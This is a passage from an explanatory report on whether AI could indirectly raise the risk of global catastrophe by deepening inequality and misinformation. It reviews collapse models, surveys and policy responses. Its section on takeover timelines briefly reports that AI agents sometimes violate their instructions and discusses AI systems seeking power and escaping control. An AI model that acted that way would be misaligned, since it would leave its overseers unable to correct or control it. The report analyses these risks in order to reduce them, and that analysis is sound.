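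| Society | Extraction rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No elites | Best rate | Stable |
| No elites | 4 times the best rate | Repeated collapse and recovery |
| No elites | 5.5 times the best rate | Permanent collapse |
| Elites consume 100 times as much | Best rate for a society without elites | Population collapses, nature recovers |
| Elites consume 100 times as much | 15 times that rate | Permanent collapse of people and nature |
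| Elites consume 10 times as much, with different birth rates | Best rate for that society | Stable |

In the fourth row, inequality alone destroys a society that uses nature sustainably, because no level of wealth keeps the populations of both classes steady. Both classes have a birth rate of 3% a year. Their death rate is 1% when they have enough and approaches 7% as their consumption falls towards zero. The number of commoners stays level when they get two-thirds of subsistence, because their death rate is then also 3%. But elites who get 100 times as much are still rich at that point, so their death rate remains 1% and their number grows by 2% a year. It stops growing only when they too are down to two-thirds of subsistence. By then, commoners get 1/150 of subsistence and are dying at almost 7% a year.

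The elite grows slowly enough for the process to look safe. The simulation starts with 100 commoners and an elite of 0.001 people (the equations allow fractions). At 2% a year, the elite reaches 20 people after 500 years and consumes as much as 2,000 commoners do. After another 180 years, about 700 elites would claim as much as 70,000 commoners, close to the most people the land can support. Motesharrei and colleagues think this delay may explain why past elites ignored warnings. Everything had gone well so far, and their wealth protected them until long after commoners had begun to starve.

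The result depends on the assumption that elites keep multiplying and nobody can reduce their share. The model leaves out taxes on the rich, workers' rebellions, and the fact that wealthy families often have few children. It also assumes that the good and bad effects of technology on resource use cancel out. Even the stable unequal society in the last row is grim. Motesharrei and colleagues balance the equations by setting the birth rate at 6.5% for commoners and 2% for elites. Commoners then get a twelfth of subsistence and die at 6.5% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 15 years.

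Motesharrei and colleagues present the model as a thought experiment and do not try to reproduce any particular collapse. The model shows that inequality could destroy a society under some conditions, but not that those conditions ever existed. It would also be a poor guide to a fully automated economy, because the elites in the model starve when they run out of workers.

### Goliath's curse

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, makes a case against inequality after examining more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He calls states and empires "Goliaths" when a few people dominate the rest by threatening violence. He thinks they arose where rulers could seize and store a resource such as grain, control the best weapons, and stop their subjects from leaving.

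In Kemp's account, elites then take more and more. Ordinary people become poorer and less healthy, officials become corrupt, and rivals fight over the spoils. A drought or invasion that the state could once have survived can now destroy it. This process resembles the accumulative hypothesis, with inequality causing much of the decline.

Kemp also questions whether collapse was always bad. After the western Roman Empire fell, many of its former subjects paid less tax and grew taller, which suggests they ate better. Histories of collapse often come from the literate elites who lost the most. However, evidence about the survivors' health leaves out the people who died, and taller skeletons may partly reflect a smaller population with more land for each person.

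### Does catastrophe make societies more equal?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel argued that only four forces have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly plagues. The Black Death killed so many workers in the fourteenth century that English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next hundred years. In Japan, the richest 1% received about a fifth of all income before the Second World War and less than a tenth by its end.

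If Scheidel is right, inequality would be high before most collapses even if it never caused one. Suppose the Gini coefficient rises by one point in every decade of peace, and each disaster reduces it to 30. If three disasters strike at random, after 100, 200 and 300 years of peace, the coefficient will be 40, 50 and 60 just before they happen. A historian who looked only at these three cases could easily conclude that inequality had destroyed all three societies.

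A better test is whether a society becomes more likely to collapse as inequality rises. Kemp and several colleagues came close to this test in a 2023 study led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer. Across 324 premodern states, the risk of collapse rose steeply during roughly their first two centuries and then levelled off. States seem to have become more fragile as they aged, possibly because of inequality, but soil exhaustion, debt and corruption can also build up over time.

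### Big houses and long-lived towns

Archaeologists can measure inequality without written records by comparing the sizes of houses. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) calculated Gini coefficients for houses in hundreds of settlements from the past 10,000 years and examined how long people had lived in each place. It compared each settlement with others in its region, because regional average durations ranged from 14 years to more than 2,000.

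More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer, but the link was weak and fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for settlement size and other differences. It was strongest for large towns in regions with many levels of settlement. Among the smallest settlements, the more unequal ones did not last as long.

Lawrence and colleagues do not think inequality made towns last longer. A large town could tax the surrounding villages, which made some residents rich and gave the town food in bad years. The size of the system could explain both its inequality and its long life. They also checked how long each settlement survived after the period its houses date from, which is close to the test Scheidel's argument calls for. More unequal settlements survived for very slightly less time, but the difference was too small to suggest that inequality either prolonged or shortened their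 survival.

Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were exceptions to the general pattern because they were large and long-lived but had relatively equal houses. Feinman (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, considers whether growth created only the potential for inequality, which some societies never realised.

These findings do not refute Kemp, because a town can outlast the state that rules it. People still live in Rome, 1,500 years after the western empire fell. House sizes may also reflect income more than wealth, and they are weak evidence about landowners who lived elsewhere. But if extreme inequality had regularly led to complete destruction, unequal settlements should have survived for noticeably less time.

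### How past societies recovered

Recovery was common but often slow. Motesharrei and colleagues cite a study of Neolithic Europe, where many regional populations fell by 30% to 60%. Most regions went through more than one boom and bust, so they must have recovered between busts. China broke apart and reunited several times. By one estimate, the Maya population fell by at least 90% after about AD 800. The old Maya cities never regained their importance, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

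A collapse can therefore be a catastrophe for everyone who lives through it but not an existential one. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on extreme risks, connects this distinction to the history of collapse in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023).

In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez judged it very unlikely that humanity would die out within a generation, even if a disaster killed 90% of people and destroyed much of the world's infrastructure. About 800 million people would survive in many different places, and they could live on stored food and salvaged goods while they learned to farm.

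A small surviving population would probably not prevent recovery by itself either. If only 80 million people survived and the population grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1%, a more typical rate before industrialisation, it would take about 4,600 years. Even 4,600 years is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

### Would a modern collapse be different?

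Past recoveries strengthen Kasirzadeh's argument that today's interconnected world might not recover from collapse as earlier societies did. Greeks lost the use of writing after their Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BC. They regained it about four centuries later by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. If every country collapsed at once, no surviving society could pass on what the others had lost.

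Kemp gives further reasons to expect a modern collapse to be worse. When states failed in the past, most people could grow their own food, while most people today have specialised jobs and depend on distant suppliers. Elites once fought for power with swords and could now use nuclear weapons. Rebuilding would also be harder because much of the most accessible coal and oil has already been used.

None of this makes a collapse permanent. The first civilisations developed without neighbours to copy, and people invented farming independently in several parts of the world. Survivors would have books, domesticated crops and enormous amounts of scrap metal, which those people lacked. They could make iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian producers still do, and generate electricity from rivers. It is less certain that they could build a whole industrial economy this way, since no society has industrialised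 without fossil fuels.

Some places might also avoid the collapse. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found in 2022 that Australia, New Zealand and a few other island countries could probably still grow enough food after a nuclear war had darkened the sky. These countries would face severe shortages of fuel and machine parts, but if their institutions survived, they could help the rest of the world recover, as the Phoenicians helped the Greeks.

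## How large is the indirect risk?

Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the risk of a global catastrophe by weakening trust and institutions. The invented numbers below give an increase of 0.1 percentage points per decade, but other numbers that are about as easy to defend give one 50 times smaller or six times larger. Respondents to international surveys rank misinformation and inequality among the world's most serious risks, but their rankings are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Whether these harms deserve as much attention as an AI takeover depends partly on how soon a takeover could happen.

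### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade is 2% if social cohesion is strong and 3% if it is weak. Suppose also that cohesion has a 30% chance of being weak without AI and a 40% chance with it. The total risk is then

*without AI: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 3% = 2.3%*

*with AI: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.4%*

By Ord's measure, AI adds 0.1 percentage points. A shorter formula gives the same answer:

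*risk added by AI = increase in the chance of weak cohesion × extra risk when cohesion is weak*

Here the added risk is 10% × 1 percentage point, or 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, that added risk would mean 800,000 more deaths on average. A risk this small would still be worth considerable effort to reduce.

The starting risk of about 2% is the only input with any outside support, and the others are guesses. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in extreme risks and "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, how likely it was that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 20% among the specialists and 9% among the superforecasters (Karger and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023), or about 2.8% and 1.2%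 per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the period.

### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes the inputs one or two at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk added by AI per decade |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points |
| AI raises the chance of weak cohesion by 2 points | 0.02 points |
| AI raises the chance of weak cohesion by 20 points | 0.2 points |
| Weak cohesion raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 2.1% | 0.01 points |
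| Weak cohesion raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 5% | 0.3 points |
| Both low values | 0.002 points |
| Both high values | 0.6 points |
| AI raises the chance of weak cohesion from 60% to 70% | 0.1 points |

The last row has the same result as the first because only the size of the increase matters. AI's contribution is no larger in a society that is already divided, unless each further loss of cohesion does more damage than the one before.

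Doubling either input doubles the result, so the less certain input matters more. That is probably the effect of weak cohesion on the chance of catastrophe, which varies 30-fold in the table, while AI's effect on cohesion varies tenfold. Researchers can run experiments on how AI changes trust, but not on how trust changes the chance of a nuclear war. The closest evidence comes from Covid-19, a disaster far below the 10% threshold. Better studies of chatbots and deepfakes would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

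The starting risk also matters if weak cohesion multiplies the risk of catastrophe rather than adding a fixed amount. In the example, weak cohesion raises that risk by half. If the risk with strong cohesion were 10%, the same proportional increase would bring it to 15%, and AI would add 0.5 percentage points.

### What the calculation leaves out

AI may increase the hazards themselves, for instance by helping someone design a virus. Suppose it doubles the risk of catastrophe, to 4% with strong cohesion and 6% with weak cohesion. The risk AI adds by weakening cohesion then also doubles, to 0.2 percentage points, because a divided society has more to cope with. This is probably the most serious omission, since AI would be both creating the danger and weakening the response to it.

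The calculation also treats a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't. If distrust raised the death toll of a pandemic from 100 million to 200 million, the result would not change, because both figures are below the threshold. A pandemic that killed 900 million people would count the same as human extinction. To estimate existential risk, we also need to guess how often a global catastrophe would cause permanent loss. If one in 20 did, the 0.1 points would become 0.005.

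The calculation also leaves out routes that bypass cohesion, such as lobbying and gradual disempowerment. Other omissions could make the estimate too high or too low. The calculation has no feedback between harms, and it ignores ways AI could speed up vaccines or improve government. It also treats the world as one society, although a political breakdown in a country with nuclear weapons would probably matter more than one in a country without them.

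### Has anyone estimated the whole chain?

No one seems to have published an estimate of the whole chain from AI to catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Kasirzadeh, and Bales describe how it might work but give no probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* deliberately gives no numerical probability of extinction, and notes that researchers have no agreed scale for measuring AI's capabilities or society's ability to control them.

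*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and geopolitical conflict, but does not quantify the steps. Chin observes that people often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment. Under their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. These tests cannot detect a loss of trust that builds up across millions of users.

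### What do experts think?

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, surveys people in business, government, universities and civil society about 33 global risks. The table gives some results from the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*.

| Risk | 2026 | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
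| Societal polarisation | 4th | 3rd | 9th |
| Inequality | 10th | 7th | 7th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |

AI's drop from 8th to 30th is probably due to a difference in survey methods. For 2026, each of the 1,302 respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis, and AI reached 8th place with only 4% of the votes. For the longer periods, the World Economic Forum asked people to score the severity of every risk from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores. A small group of very worried people can put a risk in the top ten under the first method but has little effect on an average score.

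Averages are a poor guide to catastrophe for the same reason. Suppose everyone rates misinformation a 5, while 60% of people rate an engineered pandemic a 7 and the rest rate it a 1. The pandemic averages 4.6 and ranks lower, even though most people gave it the highest possible rating. The scale also stops at 7, so a disaster that would kill a million people could get the same rating as one that would kill everyone. And a risk's rank depends on how people rate the other risks, so misinformation could rise from third to second just because people had become less worried about war.

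On another question, inequality ranked as the most interconnected risk for the second year running, the World Economic Forum reports. Each respondent chose up to five risks that a given risk was likely to trigger, and the Forum counted the choices. The result seems to fit the idea of a risk factor very well, but it reflects how many people see a connection, not how strong they think it is. Counting the arrows in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram has the same weakness. The survey also did not ask how much of the world's inequality or misinformation comes from AI.

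AI researchers give a similar impression. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 86% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, was 5%. The survey did not ask respondents to divide this risk between direct and indirect causes, so it does not show whether they considered misinformation an existential danger or just a serious problem. The answers date from late 2023, when AI was much less capable.

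### Two international assessments

Two panels of experts reviewed the research in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, considers whether damage to people's independence and judgement could accumulate across society until it crossed a threshold. It calls this "highly speculative" and says that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects. Kasirzadeh was one of the writers and Bucknall led one of the chapters, so people familiar with the idea contributed to the report.

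"Highly speculative" describes the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low, since an effect that nobody can measure could be large or small. But the lack of firm evidence is also a reason not to treat the accumulative hypothesis as established.

Bengio and colleagues are more confident about some of the earlier links. They think AI could widen income and wealth inequality within and between countries. They found documented cases of people using AI for manipulation, but judged that this was not yet widespread. They gave less space to AI's broader social effects than in their 2025 edition, partly because a new United Nations panel would cover them.

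The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI published its first findings in July. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that AI-made persuasive content is contributing to a gradual loss of reliable information, which can weaken the "shared reality" that trust and social cohesion require. It adds that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could help authoritarian rulers take control. But its main examples of how AI could lead to catastrophe are malicious use, which includes disinformation, and the loss of control over AI systems. Its summary does not explain how lost trust could lead to a global disaster.

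The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired one and co-chairs the other, and both rely on much of the same research.

### Could an AI takeover come first?

Some people who worry about catastrophe think it is a mistake to focus on the slow erosion of society. They consider an AI takeover much more dangerous and think it could happen before inequality or misinformation does much damage.

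Recent forecasts strengthen this objection. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial and deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance to the first milestone being reached before 2029.

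Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, although it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They published quickly and accept that their modelling may contain errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

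Bales's argument is especially vulnerable to such forecasts because he assumes people can keep up with the pace of change. That assumption fails if AI starts to improve itself much faster than governments can respond. Many of the harms in the chain, such as any effect of inequality on trust, may also develop slowly.

However, the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and a takeover would also require AI systems to pursue power and escape control. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and concluded that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. By July, the United Nations panel reported growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, and warned that no reliable methods yet existed for controlling highly autonomous systems.

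### Why a short timeline could make institutions matter more

The usual reply is that if the most dangerous period is about to begin, the present condition of governments and other institutions matters more, because there will be no time to repair them. Bales similarly suggests in a footnote that even if his assumptions hold only briefly, it may be important to get through that period well. He also argues that a society in crisis would be less able to stop a takeover.

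The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. In another invented example, the chance of a takeover is 10% if institutions are strong when powerful AI arrives and 13% if they are weak. Institutions already have a 30% chance of being weak, and AI raises that chance by one percentage point a year.

| | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from weakness that exists already | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points |
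| Risk from weakness that AI adds | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points |

The objection is right that AI has less time to weaken institutions if the timeline is short. AI's contribution to the risk then falls from 0.3 points to 0.06. But existing weakness adds 0.9 points in both cases, so with a short timeline it accounts for almost all of the risk from weak institutions. Improving institutions may therefore be urgent even if AI has done little to damage them, but this lends little support to the claim that AI-driven inequality and misinformation are a major cause of catastrophe.

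The size of the indirect risk depends on the gap between 10% and 13%. If a sufficiently capable AI could defeat any government, however competent, the gap would be close to zero and the state of institutions would hardly matter. But the gap might be much larger than three percentage points if governments could still prevent the takeover by regulating or pausing AI development. This is consistent with the forecast, which applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a slowdown would probably require rival companies and countries to trust one another enough to keep an agreement.

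A short timeline would also change which institutions matter. Trust between neighbours could save many lives in a pandemic, but it would do little to help a regulator inspect a dangerous model next year. The competence of a few governments and AI companies would matter more. The most important harms in this chain might then be the fastest ones, such as political spending that delays a safety law or a fake that misleads leaders during a crisis.

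Working on a smaller risk can sometimes reduce the total risk more. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and a new programme could cut that chance by a thousandth of its size, or 0.01 percentage points. Suppose another programme with the same budget could remove a fifth of a 0.1% indirect risk, or 0.02 points, which is twice as much. To compare real programmes, we would need to know how well each one works as well as how large each risk is.

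### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Other critics think extinction already gets too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle also supports taking indirect risks seriously, but it does not help much with choosing between them, because almost any social problem has some small chance of contributing to a disaster.

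*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that safety researchers may underestimate harms that build up through everyday use of AI. These harms are hard to notice, measure and blame on AI, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered plague is easy to imagine. The paper calls this underestimation "trajectory neglect", but does not claim that the harms are worse than extinction.

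*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether existential warnings distract the public from immediate harms. The experiments included 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

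The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

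*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites this result as evidence that people who worry about one danger from AI do not usually worry less about the others. That seems right about public opinion. But participants rated each danger separately, so they did not have to choose between them. A research funder with a fixed budget does have to choose, as does a parliament with time to pass only one AI law. The experiments did not test whether concern about one danger diverts money or legislation from others, or whether safety researchers overlook slow harms.

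Campaigns for stricter AI rules may win more public support by focusing on present harms than on extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to keep people mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. However, the experiments by Granulo and colleagues suggest that messages about job losses could lower trust in democracy.

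## What could reduce the risk?

Researchers and politicians have proposed measures for each step by which AI could indirectly lead to catastrophe. There is some evidence of how well these measures work on the step they target, but nobody has tested whether any of them lowers the risk of catastrophe. Disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and similar preparations have the strongest case, because they would help even if AI did little harm to trust. Several other measures conflict with each other. For example, a government that owns shares in AI companies would lose money by regulating them.

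### Taxing large fortunes

Income taxes mostly don't reach the growth of AI fortunes, because founders owe nothing on shares they have not sold. A wealth tax covers those shares. The biggest recent American test was California's Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that it failed in November. California's billionaires own more than $2 trillion, so the tax could have raised about $100 billion if they had all stayed and paid.

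Many opponents of the tax feared that billionaires would leave California. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, started cutting ties with the state before the vote. California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* warns that billionaires who left would also stop paying state income tax. The measure covered anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026, but a court might have rejected that rule. The tax would also have added paperwork. According to Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, all 19 million people who file income tax returns in the state would have had to declare whether they were worth more than $1 billion.

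Evidence from Scandinavia suggests that national wealth taxes drive few people away. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen et al., 2024) estimates that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. A state tax would probably drive away more, because moving from California to Nevada is much easier than leaving Sweden. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed Proposition 40 but supports a national minimum tax.

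The campaign also showed how rich people can use their money to protect their wealth. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters, and Brin alone gave more than $100 million. But Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association also opposed the tax, so it might have failed anyway. Its supporters say they may try again in 2028. In October 2025, France's National Assembly rejected a yearly minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million.

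### A public stake in AI companies

Governments could also take shares in AI companies instead of money. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, by Senator Bernie Sanders, proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to citizens and appoint half of each company's board. Sanders argues that the public is owed a share because AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective work.

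His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Paying about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund, so the fund would shrink unless its investments returned at least that much. If the richest 1% own half of the stock the fund would take, their share of American wealth would fall from 31.7% to just under 30%.

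OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a 5% stake instead. On the same assumptions, that would pay each American about $100 a year. No other large AI company has said it would take part. Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Altman had earlier proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after nearly 30 years.

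None of these plans is close to taking effect. Sanders introduced his bill in June 2026, but Congress has not passed it. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with the industry, but had released no details by July. The government has made smaller deals before, such as its $8.9 billion investment in Intel, a chipmaker.

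A public stake in AI companies could make safety rules harder to pass. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) points out that the government would have a financial reason to help these companies grow. If a safety rule lowered their share prices by 2%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $140 billion, or about $410 per citizen, and voters counting on dividends might object. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may support such a fund partly to protect themselves from regulation.

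Sanders would reply that board seats and voting shares let the government block dangerous decisions. That is better than a stake without votes, which would give the government the same financial interest but no control. But board members appointed by a reckless government might push a cautious company to move faster. A fund that invested across the whole economy would have less to lose from AI regulation. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, avoids much of this conflict of interest by investing only abroad.

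### Cash payments and competition

Cash payments can help people who lose their wages, regardless of who owns the AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI proposed unemployment benefits, cash and training vouchers in a policy paper published in April 2026. These would start automatically when warning indicators crossed a threshold and stop when conditions improved, so people would not have to wait for a divided legislature to act. Riso notes that real wages lagged behind productivity for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until labour laws, public education and social insurance spread the gains. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory, so they are far from a plan a government could adopt.

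An experiment in Finland gives some evidence that cash could also protect trust. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. Recipients reported more trust in other people and in institutions than a control group did, according to *The Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018 in Finland* (Kangas and colleagues, 2019). But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey. The payment also mostly replaced existing benefits, so people may have become more trusting because they faced less bureaucracy.

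A larger American experiment, partly funded by Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week than the control group, and the money had little effect on their political attitudes. Giving the same amount to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, well over half of what the federal government collects. Payments limited to people who had lost their jobs would cost much less, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

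Competition policy tries to stop large profits from arising. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He did not make it sell its Chrome browser. More competition should lower prices, but it does not necessarily spread ownership. When the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller owned shares in all the resulting companies and became richer.

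Competition may also make AI more dangerous if companies skip safety tests to keep up with each other. Laws against collusion can discourage them from agreeing to slow down. Competition policy may conflict with public ownership. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that a government that owned shares in the dominant companies would be tempted to protect them from new rivals.

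### Labels of origin

Labels can tell people that AI made a picture or text. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must add marks to its output that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter requirements for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

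The marks are useful only if platforms keep them and show them to users. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video that carried a standard digital record of its origin to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Propagandists can also use models that add no marks.

Even labels that work can make people doubt true headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without human help.

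A missing label can mislead people too. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. If most AI-made images carried a label, an unlabelled fake might be more convincing than it is now. Labels showing where content came from also wouldn't have helped with the *Chicago Tribune* story that discouraged vaccination, because it was accurate and written by people.

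Platforms could verify that an account belongs to a real person. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, recommend digital credentials that prove someone is human without revealing who they are. This would make swarms of fake accounts more expensive to run. But people who distrust the issuer, such as a government or technology company, may refuse to apply.

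### Corrections from other users

On X, users can write corrections, called Community Notes, for misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so a political faction can't publish a note just by having the most members.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most reposts happened before the note appeared. If a claim would have had 1,000 reposts and 750 came before the note, cutting the other 250 by 46% prevents 115 reposts. Most notes never appear, often because too few people with opposing views approve them.

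Governments may be able to reduce the risk by rebutting misinformation quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Taiwanese agencies aimed to publish accurate and funny replies within minutes of spotting a hoax. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues like this approach because it leaves everyone free to speak, but they note that AI could produce hoaxes faster than even a well-prepared agency can answer them. AI can also help correct misinformation, since talking with a chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

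Rules about online content can increase the distrust they are meant to reduce. If officials delete a post that later turns out to be true, people have a reason to doubt the next correction. Many American politicians already regard the EU's rules for platforms as censorship. In December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write those rules, from entering the country. Corrections that include an explanation may do less damage. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that 1,810 Americans trusted notes with an explanation more than warnings without one, whatever their politics.

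### Can AI help people agree?

AI can also help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. It worked in four steps:

1. The members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
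2. The AI drafted many possible group statements and predicted how each member would rank them.
3. It used those predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements.
4. Members criticised the winner, and the AI revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, who could earn a bonus for writing a popular statement, so trained professionals might have done better. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points, roughly what would happen if 4 people in 100 changed sides. The revised statements reflected minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. The experiment did not test whether people trusted one another more a month later.

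Later trials used AI-assisted discussion for real decisions. In 2024, Taiwan invited 447 randomly selected citizens to discuss deepfake advertisements in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The participants wanted to make platforms liable for such advertisements, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount. A law passed with support from several parties, and advertisements that impersonated public figures fell by 94% within a year. The law probably caused most of that decline, but the assembly may have made the law easier to pass.

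In early 2025, almost 8,000 people took part in an online consultation about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and Google's AI summarised their ideas. Participants agreed on far more than might be expected from their national politics. However, they had chosen to take part, and local questions about roads and restaurants are less divisive than abortion or immigration.

These methods reach few people directly. Even if all 447 Taiwanese participants became much more trusting, the country's average would hardly change. The larger benefit would come from laws that people on both sides accept, which requires people who didn't take part to trust the process. That trust may be difficult to earn if AI runs it. In a 2025 experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be worse. Some caution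 is reasonable, because a company that trained the AI mediator could tilt its statements towards the company's own views.

### Preparations that need little trust

Some measures reduce the damage from a disaster even if people remain divided. Health agencies can test sewage for viruses without asking anyone to visit a clinic. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was known to be paralysed, and the government offered a vaccine to children aged one to nine. Parents still had to accept the vaccine, so sewage testing gives a distrustful society an earlier warning but doesn't guarantee a good response.

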